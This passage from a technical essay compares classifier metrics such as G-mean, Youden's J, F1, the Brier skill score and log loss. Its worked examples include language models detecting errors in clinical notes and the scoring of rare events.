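By this standard, nearest neighbour did worse than a coin toss throughout, and C4.5 did so on the first set of slicks when all 350 negatives were included. Both may still have learned something. Kubat and colleagues published no sensitivities or specificities for these tests, but a tree that found 5 of the 21 slicks and wrongly flagged 8 of the 350 negatives would have a G-mean of 48.2%, the same as C4.5's. Its J would be 0.22, and 5 of its 13 alarms would be correct. A coin toss would find about half of the slicks but would also raise about 175 false alarms.

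A classifier that makes few positive predictions can therefore have skill and still have a G-mean below 0.5, which is easy to misread as a lack of skill when the class is rare. J does not have this problem because it is 0 for every kind of random guessing.

### The chance of labelling a pair correctly

The square of the G-mean, *G*², is the probability that the classifier correctly labels both a positive and a negative drawn independently at random. It labels the positive correctly with probability equal to its sensitivity and the negative with probability equal to its specificity. Because the draws are independent, the probability that both labels are correct is the product of the two.

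The error predictor from the beginning flagged 30 of 50 wrong answers and left 900 of 950 correct ones unflagged. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, and the predictor labels both answers correctly in 30 × 900 = 27,000 of these pairs, or 57%. The G-mean is the square root of this share, 0.75. On the first set of slicks with all 350 negatives, the share is 46% for SHRINK and 23% for C4.5, compared with 25% for a coin toss.

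Biostatisticians arrived at the same product separately. Liu (2012), in *Classification accuracy and cut point selection*, called it the concordance probability and proposed choosing the threshold of a medical test to maximise it. Rota, Antolini and Valsecchi (2015), in *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers*, describe it as the area of a rectangle in ROC space whose width is specificity and whose height is sensitivity. The rectangle fits under the ROC curve, the line traced by all possible thresholds, so *G*² cannot exceed AUROC. Comparing pairs of one positive and one negative gives the same bound. *G*² is the share of pairs in which the threshold classifies both members correctly. The positive has the higher score in every such pair, and AUROC counts all pairs in which the positive scores higher.

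The G-mean and J often lead to the same threshold. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread, both measures are highest halfway between the two averages. With skewed distributions, the best thresholds can differ. In a set of examples from *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis* (Unal, 2017), the best threshold for the weakest test is 1.12 for J and 1.35 for the G-mean. For the strongest test, the thresholds are 3.42 and 3.38.

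The product may give more accurate thresholds than J when data are scarce. Rota and colleagues simulated samples of 50 patients, half of them diseased, in which the true best threshold was the same for both criteria. For a weak test, thresholds chosen by J had a mean squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.13 for those chosen by the product. This is probably because J is nearly flat for a weak test, so chance can move its maximum towards an extreme threshold, where the product is small. For a strong test, the errors were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.11. Choosing the point closest to the top left corner of ROC space was more accurate than both methods for both tests.

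### Other measures with similar names

Openlayer is not the only source to call the square root of precision times recall a "geometric mean". *The Dutch Draw* lists that measure as "G-mean 1", also known as the Fowlkes–Mallows index. It lists the square root of sensitivity times specificity as "G-mean 2". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) uses the formula for G-mean 1 but calls it the "F-measure" and describes it as a harmonic mean.

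The two G-means can rank classifiers in opposite orders. The tree that found 5 slicks with 13 alarms has a G-mean 2 of 0.48, slightly below the coin toss's 0.50. But its G-mean 1 is 0.30, well above the coin toss's 0.17, because G-mean 1 includes precision and almost all of the coin's alarms are false.

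## Language models checking clinical notes: what the G-mean shows and F1 hides

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, and it can give a very different result from the G-mean even when the two classes are about the same size. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested whether language models can find mistakes in clinical notes. The models with the highest F1 were often the ones that flagged nearly every note as containing a mistake.

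The notes come in pairs that describe the same case and differ by one sentence. One version is correct and the other contains an error, such as the wrong bacterium given as the cause of an infection. A model reads each note without seeing its partner and labels it correct or incorrect. Because the models check notes rather than another model's answers, they are not strictly predictors of model errors. The errors are also common, appearing in about half of the notes in three of the four test sets and in 64% of the Japanese notes.

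Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all of which a hospital could run on its own computers. They ran each model on each test set four times, once for each combination of two prompts and two ways of generating text, for 240 runs in all. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous.

In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 although balanced accuracy was at most 0.6. An F1 of 0.5 is easy to reach on these data, because a model that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67 when the classes are equal and 0.78 on the Japanese notes. Only 2 of the 60 Japanese runs had an F1 above 0.78.

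The study's main measure is pair success, the share of pairs in which a model flags the faulty note and clears the correct one. The table gives the correlations among F1, pair success and the share of notes flagged across the 15 models.

| Test set | Faulty notes | Correct notes | Share flagged and F1 | Share flagged and pair success | F1 and pair success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEC, English | 311 | 286 | +0.95 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
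| MedErrBench, English | 104 | 104 | +0.41 | −0.74 | +0.31 |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 100 | 100 | +0.91 | −0.53 | −0.14 |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 190 | 105 | +0.96 | −0.48 | −0.23 |
| All four | 705 | 595 | +0.85 | −0.49 | −0.06 |

Models that flagged more notes had a higher F1 but got fewer pairs right. Pair success cannot exceed the smaller of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that flags almost everything fails almost every pair. On three of the test sets, no model was in the top three for both F1 and pair success. The exception was the English part of MedErrBench, where several models were clearly better than chance.

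### Similar F1, different models

The next table gives each model's average sensitivity and specificity over its 16 runs. The other columns are calculated from these averages, assuming equal numbers of faulty and correct notes. UltraMedical 70B is a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.942 | 0.072 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
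| Qwen 3-32B | 0.694 | 0.514 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 0.470 | 0.735 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Flags every note | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Gemma has a slightly higher F1 than Qwen, but its balanced accuracy is barely better than guessing and its G-mean is far lower than Qwen's. UltraMedical separates faulty notes from correct ones about as well as Qwen does, but its F1 is 0.10 lower because it flags fewer notes.

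A little algebra shows why flagging more raises F1. When the classes are equal, one can divide the counts in 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) by the size of a class. The term 2TP becomes twice the sensitivity *s*, and FP + FN becomes 2(1 − *A*), where *A* is balanced accuracy. Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{s}{s + 1 - A}$$

If the balanced accuracy *A* stays the same, F1 rises with sensitivity. A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.6 can have an F1 of 0.33 if it flags very little (sensitivity 0.2, specificity 1) or 0.71 if it flags a lot (sensitivity 1, specificity 0.2). Its G-mean is 0.45 in both cases, and reaches 0.60 when sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a balanced accuracy of 0.9, F1 can only vary between 0.89 and 0.91. Zhang and Beheshti also say that the problem is serious for weak detectors and nearly disappears for strong ones.

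Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when a classifier's scores contain no information, flagging everything maximizes expected F1, whatever the base rate. They also showed that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. If the best F1 a weak detector can reach is 0.70, it maximizes F1 by flagging every note with at least a 35% chance of an error.

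Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 57% of the English MedErrBench notes with the cautious prompt and 96% with the neutral prompt. F1 barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69, but the G-mean fell from 0.68 to 0.30. In both runs the model always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause the difference. Across all four runs on these notes, the model's pair success ranged from 9% to 45%.

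F1 can also rank a weak model above a much better one. Zhang and Beheshti ran GPT-5 mini, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, on the MEDEC notes for comparison. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, while Gemma 3-4B did so in 5.5%. Yet GPT-5 mini's F1 was 0.66, and Gemma's averaged 0.68. The G-mean was about 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and about 0.26 for Gemma. This is one model on one test set, and the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

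### Swapping the classes

For Gemma, the choice of positive class makes a very large difference to F1. Suppose that it reads 500 faulty and 500 correct notes. At its average rates, it flags 471 of the faulty notes and 464 of the correct ones, and clears 29 faulty notes and 36 correct ones. If faulty notes are the positives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 471}{2 \times 471 + 464 + 29} = 0.66$$

If correct notes are the positives instead, the 36 correct notes that Gemma cleared take the place of the 471:

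$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 36}{2 \times 36 + 29 + 464} = 0.13$$

Gemma makes the same 493 mistakes whichever class is treated as positive, and its G-mean is 0.26 in both cases. F1 changes because its formula leaves out the true negatives. When notes with errors are the positive class, these are the 36 correct notes that Gemma cleared.

The swap reverses the order of the three models:

| Model | F1, faulty notes positive | F1, correct notes positive | G-mean, either way |
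|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The difference can be more extreme when one class is rare. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) has an example with 50 cases in one class and 9,950 in the other, in which a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly. Its F1 is 0.95 if the large class is treated as positive and 0.08 if the small one is, while its G-mean is 0.90 either way.

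Some benchmarks avoid choosing one positive class by using both. *PRMBench* (2025), which tests models that check reasoning step by step, computes F1 with each class as the positive one and takes a weighted sum. With equal weights, Qwen and UltraMedical would both score 0.60 and Gemma 0.39. Unlike the G-mean, such averages still depend on the base rate.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 3,400 solutions to maths problems. A model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The paper reports an "F1" that is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, chosen to penalise both models that criticise everything and models that miss errors. This differs from an ordinary F1, so the two are not comparable. It is close to the G-mean, except that finding an error requires naming the right step. The harmonic mean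 of Gemma's sensitivity and specificity is 0.13, and Qwen's is 0.59.

### The case for F1

F1 leaves out true negatives, which is sometimes appropriate. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace F1 to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval. Someone searching a collection of documents wants to find the relevant ones, which recall measures, without reading many irrelevant ones, which precision measures. The many irrelevant documents that the search correctly leaves out are the true negatives, and they make no difference to the user.

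Including true negatives can even be misleading. Suppose someone added 1,000 correct notes to the test above, all so simple that any model would clear them. Gemma's specificity would rise from 0.07 to 0.69 and its G-mean from 0.26 to 0.81, although it would be no better at judging the original notes. Its F1 would still be 0.66. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists the fact that F1 ignores true negatives as a flaw, but accepts that F1 is reasonable for someone interested in only one class. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024), which calls the G-mean "geometric accuracy", likewise argues that whether a measure should ignore part of the confusion matrix depends on the problem.

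F1 also includes precision, which matters to the people who read the flagged notes. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about pop-up alerts in patients' electronic records. Clinicians described ignoring alerts after too many false ones, though they would tolerate more false alarms about serious dangers. The one information-systems employee interviewed considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. The sample was small and most of the clinicians invited did not reply, but earlier research also found that clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts. The G-mean does not include precision, so it can be high even when most of a detector's flags are false. In the example with 50 rare cases, the G-mean is 0.90 although only 4% of the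 flags are correct, so the low F1 of 0.08 is a useful warning.

This defence doesn't work for the clinical notes, because F1 ranks these three models in the reverse order of their precision. Precision, calculated from the average rates, is 0.50 for Gemma, 0.59 for Qwen and 0.64 for UltraMedical. When half of the notes are faulty, even flagging every note gives a precision of 0.50. Precision therefore varies much less between these models than sensitivity does, and sensitivity largely determines F1.

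True negatives also matter if the aim is to save clinicians' time. Zhang and Beheshti suggest that models with high sensitivity might still be useful as a first filter, with a human reviewing every flagged note, if errors are common enough and the false alarms don't wear out the reviewers. Gemma would be a poor filter. Of the 1,000 notes above, it would flag 935 for review and clear 65. About 45% of the cleared notes contain an error, compared with 50% of the flagged ones, so the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the flags. A filter must safely clear many notes to be useful, which requires specificity as well as sensitivity.

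*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) evaluates classifiers that judge the outputs of language models. In one of its examples, F1 does reward precision. Two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contain one. The F1 and G-mean columns are calculated from the counts.

| Judge | Violations found | False alarms | Precision | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
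| A | 63 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| B | 47 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Here, unlike on the clinical notes, F1 is higher for judge B, which flags less, because violations are rarer and false alarms lower precision more. Judge A finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. A reviewer willing to make four wasted checks to find one more violation should choose A, while one with little time might prefer B. Collot and colleagues consider A the right choice, but they want to compare how often different models break the rules, which doesn't require anyone to read the flags.

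### Getting both notes right

As the oil slick example showed, the square of the G-mean is the probability of labelling both members of a random pair correctly, but only if the members are drawn independently. Clinical notes about the same case are not independent. Zhang and Beheshti compared the share of pairs labelled correctly with sensitivity times specificity for every combination of model and test set. On average, the share was 0.73 times the product, and it was lower than the product in all 60 combinations. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 mini, which labelled 42.3% of pairs correctly, compared with a product of 47.1%.

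The reason is that the two notes are nearly identical, so a model tends to give them the same verdict. The next table shows 100 pairs judged by two imaginary models, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5.

| Verdicts on the pair | Independent verdicts | Correlated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both notes right | 35 | 25 |
| Both notes flagged | 35 | 45 |
| Both notes cleared | 15 | 25 |
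| Both notes wrong | 15 | 5 |

Both models flag 70 faulty notes and clear 50 correct ones, so they have the same G-mean. Pair success equals sensitivity times specificity, minus the covariance of the two verdicts. That covariance is 0.10 for the model with correlated verdicts. When a model tends to flag both notes or neither, being right about one makes it less likely to be right about the other.

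Each model had to copy the part of the note it marked as wrong, and the copied text fits this explanation. In the MEDEC pairs where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the sentence with the error in the faulty note about 69% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence chosen at random. In 38% of these pairs it also quoted the corresponding sentence in the correct note. The models often found the right sentence but failed to distinguish the wrong version from the correct one. On the Japanese notes, the reuse of correct notes may also exaggerate the correlation, since 190 faulty notes share 105 correct ones and a single false alarm can count against several pairs.

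Averaging also exaggerates it, on all four test sets. The study's expected values match the published results of the individual runs only if one first averages sensitivity and specificity over a model's four runs and then multiplies them. That overstates what independent verdicts would achieve when a model's flagging rate changes a lot between prompts. Qwen 3-8B on the MEDEC notes is a clear case:

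| Qwen 3-8B, most likely next word | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two rates | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The model was unbalanced with either prompt, but averaging its rates across runs makes it look balanced. Multiplying the rates within each run before averaging lowers the expected pair success over the whole study from 21.9% to about 19%. The actual figure was 15.4%, so this removes nearly half of the gap between expected and actual success. The verdicts are still correlated, but less strongly than the ratio of 0.73 suggests.

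The G-means calculated above from average rates are too high for the same reason. Averaging the G-means of the individual runs gives 0.55 for Qwen 3-32B, 0.52 for UltraMedical 70B and 0.21 for Gemma. These three models stay in the same order, but some others do not. Qwen 3-8B has a higher G-mean than the smaller Qwen 3-4B when it is calculated from average rates (0.53 against 0.48), but a lower one when the G-means of the runs are averaged (0.40 against 0.45). Qwen 3-4B also got more pairs right (17.0% against 12.1%). Balanced accuracy and Youden's J do not have this problem because they are based on the sum of the two rates, so averaging the rates first gives the same result.

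Zhang and Beheshti emphasise that 13 of the 15 models had a pair success below the 25% that coin tosses would achieve on balanced data. Most of the models are still no worse than guessing, because coin tosses also get both notes wrong in another 25% of pairs. The share of pairs with both notes right minus the share with both wrong always equals J, however strongly the verdicts are correlated. In the example with 100 pairs, this difference is 35 − 15 for independent verdicts and 25 − 5 for correlated ones, so J is 0.2 in both cases.

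Llama 3.1-70B got 20.0% of pairs right, and its average J of 0.15 implies that it got both notes wrong in only about 5%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was therefore right about four times out of five. But it gave both notes the same verdict in about three quarters of the pairs. Eight of the 15 models have a J below 0.06, so they could hardly distinguish faulty notes from correct ones. One of these, Gemma 3-4B, has the highest F1 of any model on the MEDEC notes.

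## One error predictor as errors fall from half of cases to one in a thousand

About half of the clinical notes contained an error, but a model that people rely on may make a mistake only once in a hundred or a thousand answers. To isolate the effect of rarity, the table scores a hypothetical error predictor at four base rates. At every base rate, it flags 80% of wrong answers and leaves 90% of correct ones unflagged.

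| Base rate | G-mean | Precision | F1 | Best BSS from the label | BSS, labels read as 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.31 | −0.22 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.051 | −9.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.005 | −99 |

The last two columns are based on probabilities assigned to the labels in the same two ways as for Finley's warnings. The first column uses observed frequencies, and the second uses 1s and 0s.

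### How each column follows from the base rate

The G-mean is √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, and the base rate does not appear in it.

For precision, it is easiest to use odds. The predictor flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, so a flag makes the odds of an error eight times higher:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1}$$

At a base rate of 50%, a flag raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 1:1 to 8:1, a precision of 0.89. At 0.1%, it raises them from 1:999 to 8:999, a precision of 0.008. In 100,000 answers with 100 errors, the predictor flags 80 wrong answers and 9,990 correct ones.

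F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The denominator equals the number of flags plus the number of errors, so F1 in the same 100,000 answers is 160/(10,070 + 100), or 0.016.

The best BSS obtainable from a label is the squared Matthews correlation. If *w* is the share of answers flagged, the covariance between flag and error is π(1 − π)*J*. Squaring it and dividing by the two variances gives

$$\text{BSS}_{\text{best}} = J^2\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{w(1-w)}$$

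Youden's J is 0.7 at every base rate. As errors become rare, almost all flags are false alarms and *w* settles near 0.1. The denominator of the best BSS then barely changes while the numerator keeps shrinking, so the best BSS is about 5.4 times the base rate. Precision is about 8 times the base rate.

For labels read as 1 and 0, the Brier score is the share of wrong labels, π × 0.2 + (1 − π) × 0.1. Dividing by π(1 − π) gives

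$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{1-\pi} - \frac{0.1}{\pi}$$

The last term, the penalty for false alarms, is 0.2 when half of the answers are wrong and 100 when one in a thousand is wrong.

### What a constant G-mean leaves out

Collot and colleagues want a measure of judges to stay the same when the class balance of the test data changes, which makes sense for comparing predictors tested on different data. But the G-mean also changes very little when a predictor improves in the way that matters most for rare errors.

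Suppose developers cut the false alarms in those 100,000 answers from 9,990 to 90, and the predictor still finds 80 of the 100 errors. Precision rises from 0.008 to 0.47 and the best BSS from 0.005 to 0.38. The G-mean rises only from 0.85 to 0.89, because specificity was already 0.90 and could not exceed 1.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a real example in its predictions of cardiac arrest among hospital patients, where 2.3% of cases were positive. On 1,787 test cases, the original predictions had a recall of 0.425, a precision of 0.037 and an accuracy of 0.741. These figures imply that they found about 17 of 40 arrests and raised about 440 false alarms. The G-mean is then 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 of a coin toss, and the highest BSS these predictions could reach is 0.003. A correction step removed about 70 false alarms but found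 no more arrests, raising precision to 0.044 and the G-mean to 0.58.

The G-mean also favours a low threshold. Flagging an answer with risk *q* raises sensitivity in proportion to *q*/π and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − *q*)/(1 − π), so J rises whenever *q* exceeds the base rate π. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) states the same rule. The G-mean rises under nearly the same condition, when the answer's odds of being wrong exceed the base-rate odds times sensitivity/specificity. With a base rate of 0.1%, flagging answers with a 0.2% risk raises J, although 499 out of 500 of those flags are false.

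Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, studied how the best threshold moves as events become rarer, in simulations with base rates from 1% down to one in a million. The thresholds that maximise accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation drifted towards 0 or 1, where a predictor flags everything or nothing. Nikolopoulos proposes a measure that depends only on sensitivity and specificity:

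$$M = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\alpha(1-\text{specificity}) + 1 - \alpha}$$

The user sets α between 0 and 1 to express how undesirable false alarms are. Nikolopoulos lists balanced accuracy among the unstable measures, but it meets the paper's condition for stability because it weights the two rates equally at every base rate. The best threshold for the G-mean is stable in the same sense. If the scores of wrong and correct answers keep their distributions, the same cut-off on those scores is best at every base rate. The threshold moves towards 0 as errors become rarer only if one expresses it as a calibrated probability.

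The proposed measure also depends heavily on α. A predictor that flags every case always scores 1. One that finds 40% of the errors with no false alarms scores only 0.8 when α = 0.5, but 4 when α = 0.9.

### When rarer events are easier to detect

A real predictor's sensitivity and specificity usually change with the base rate. Baggio and Muzy examine a simple model in which a weather variable is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed. An event occurs when the sum exceeds a limit, so raising the limit makes events rarer. The next table is calculated from their model, with equal variance in the two parts, for an ideal forecaster who always knows the true probability. The threshold for J and the G-mean is the base rate.

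| Base rate | BSS | Youden's J | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The two kinds of measure move in opposite directions, although the forecaster is perfect throughout. Extreme values seldom occur unless the predictable part is high, so the forecaster can flag nearly all of them. But even when the predictable part is high, the variable usually stays below the limit, so most warnings are false and few forecast probabilities come close to 100%.

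Predictors that must learn from data gain less from this. Baggio and Muzy trained small neural networks on 32,768 simulated cases, which contain only about 33 events at a base rate of 0.1%. When a network learned only from yes/no labels, J first rose and then fell as events became rarer. A network that learned to predict the variable itself kept improving, because it could also learn from values below the limit.

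It is unclear whether language models' errors behave like this. A good model's remaining mistakes may be subtle rather than extreme. On LiveClawBench, for example, the strongest agents' failures were the hardest to predict within a task.

### A low skill score can still be useful

A predictor with a BSS of only 0.17 can be valuable when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the predictor flags 200 answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. If its probabilities are calibrated, it gives each flagged answer a 30% risk of error and each of the other 9,800 a risk of about 0.4%.

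| Review list | Answers flagged | Errors found | Precision | G-mean | Best BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Broad (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9) | 1,070 | 80 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.051 |
| Random | 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |

Someone who reviews the narrow list finds 30 times as many errors as someone who reviews 200 answers at random. The BSS is low because squared error remains high for both the flagged and the unflagged answers. The squared errors add up to 99 for the base-rate forecast and 82 for the predictor. The flagged answers contribute 42 of the 82, because no single probability can fit a group in which 30% are wrong and 70% are right. Almost all of the other 40 comes from the 40 errors the predictor missed.

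The G-mean and the BSS rank the two predictors in opposite orders. The broad list contains 20 more errors but requires 870 more checks, so the better choice depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed error does.

### Very small probabilities

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, even when one is a hundred times another, because its expected penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true risk. Suppose every answer has a 1% risk of error and a predictor predicts 0.01%. The penalty is 0.0099², or about 0.0001, which is 1% of the reference forecast's Brier score of 0.0099.

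Log loss reacts much more strongly. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The next table shows how much each forecast adds to the loss, as a percentage of the loss from the correct forecast of 1%.

| Forecast, when the true risk is 1% | Added Brier score | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 65% |
| 0 | 1% | infinite |

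In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson considers this a reason to abandon the score. In one example, an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 while another always gives it 1/4. The Brier score prefers the first forecast, which Jewson calls "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens regularly, to the second, which is merely too high. Jewson recommends judging forecasts by the probability they gave to the observed outcomes, which amounts to using log loss.

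Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, draw a milder conclusion from the same property. They use a true probability of 0.001, comparable to estimates for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before it struck. A forecast of 0 then has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002. They suggest log loss where overconfidence could lead to deaths, such as in an alarm system, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

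Jewson's argument depends on how people use the forecast. An operator who reviews any answer with a risk above 5% will treat forecasts of 0.01%, 1% and 2% identically. But an operator who runs a million answers without review needs to know whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, because the first means about 100 errors and the second about 10,000.

### The log skill score

The log skill score is the BSS with log loss in place of the Brier score. When the reference is the base rate, it is McFadden's pseudo-R². *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a version of it as the main measure, partly because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1.

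It falls much more slowly than the BSS as errors become rare. For the predictor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, with calibrated probabilities, the two scores are:

| Base rate | BSS | Log skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.051 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.17 |

When errors are rare, all of this predictor's probabilities are small, and the Brier score squares the differences between them. The predictor's improvement on the reference is therefore proportional to π², while the reference's score is close to π, so the BSS shrinks in proportion to π. In log loss, the improvement is about 1.36π and the reference scores about π(1 + ln(1/π)), so the ratio of the two shrinks only with the logarithm of the base rate.

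The main objection to the log skill score is that one very confident mistake can dominate the result. On 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, the predictor with the narrow review list has a log skill score of about 0.32. If it had given one of the missed errors a risk of one in a million instead of 0.4%, the log skill score would fall by 0.15 and the BSS by less than 0.001. If a predictor gives a wrong answer an error probability of 0, the log loss is infinite. This can easily happen with language models that state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Evaluators can replace 0 with a small number such as 0.0001, but then the score depends on which number they choose.

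In the simulations in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), the error bars for log loss were much larger for some methods, especially random forests, which often gave extreme probabilities. Log loss still ranked the methods largely as the Brier score did. With very small samples and rare events, the BSS reversed the ranking that the raw Brier score gave. The BSS and the Brier score always rank methods the same way on a single test set, so this reversal can only come from averaging over many test sets.

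Earthquake researchers have also tried a betting score, in which each forecaster's gain or loss depends on how its rivals did. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is generally improper. For example, if the true probability is 0.001 and the rival forecasts 0.004, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by forecasting 0 instead of 0.001.

### Scoring each class separately

The stratified Brier score gives the mean squared error separately for positive and negative cases. The ordinary Brier score averages the two, weighted by the base rate, so rare positives hardly affect it.

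Więckowska, Kubiak and Guzik (2025), in *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification*, measured both parts as they varied the share of patients with heart disease. At each base rate, they fitted a logistic regression on age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to 1,000 training samples of 300 patients, and tested each model on 100 other patients. The positive class is heart disease. The BSS column is calculated from their averages.

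| Share with disease | BS | BS, diseased | BS, healthy | BSS | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.214 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.702 | 0.017 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.954 | 0.002 | about −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.003 |

The raw Brier score improves from 0.209 to 0.011 while the models become nearly useless for patients who have the disease. At a base rate of 1%, the models give these patients such low probabilities that the mean squared error for them is 0.954. The Matthews correlation was undefined for 912 of the 1,000 test sets at that base rate, because the models gave every patient in the set the same label at a threshold of 0.5. The G-mean would be 0 in all of those sets.

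At a base rate of 1%, each of these models learned from only three positive cases, so the results combine the effect of rarity on the measures with the effect of poor training. The fall in AUROC suggests that the models themselves got somewhat worse.

Each part of the stratified score needs to be compared with the reference forecast, which gives everyone a 1% risk and scores 0.980 on the diseased patients and 0.0001 on the healthy ones. The models were slightly better than the reference on the diseased patients but about 20 times worse on the healthy ones. Since 99% of the patients were healthy, the overall skill was negative.

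Neither part is a proper score on its own. For example, a forecast of 100% for every case scores a perfect 0 on the positives. An equal-weight average of the two parts isn't proper either. With a base rate of 1%, a forecaster minimises it by giving 50% to a case with a 1% risk and 98% to a case with a 30% risk. The parts help show where a predictor fails, but an evaluator who wants honest probabilities should rank predictors by the ordinary Brier score or log loss.

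Więckowska and Guzik (2026), in *Usmile likelihood evaluation provides robust threshold free assessment of binary classification models*, apply the same idea to log loss. Their relative likelihood ratio is a log skill score with a separate value for each class. They used it to choose a model's variables on simulated data with 10% positives. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.81, compared with 0.70 when they chose variables by AUROC. The two models' AUROCs were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.89. On balanced data sets, the two methods did about equally well, so the advantage may be specific to imbalanced data. The evidence comes from simulations with 1,000 cases each.

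### Ten errors in a thousand cases

The precision of all these score estimates depends mainly on the number of errors in the test. Suppose a test of 1,000 answers contains 10 errors and the predictor flags 6 of them, along with 14 correct answers. Sensitivity is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.15. The standard error of specificity is only 0.004, because specificity is estimated from the 990 correct answers.

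The G-mean is 0.77. Ignoring the small uncertainty in specificity, its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(G) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}}} \times \text{SE}(\text{sensitivity}) \approx 0.10$$

METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, part of the documentation for software that checks weather forecasts, recommends Wilson's interval for proportions such as sensitivity over the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If a predictor catches 6 of 10 errors, Wilson's 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.31 to 0.83, which corresponds to a G-mean of 0.56 to 0.91. This range includes the G-means of both the narrow and the broad predictor above. Adding 9,000 correct answers to the test would hardly narrow the range. Reducing the standard error of sensitivity to 0.05 takes about 96 errors, which requires testing about 9,600 answers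 at a base rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%.

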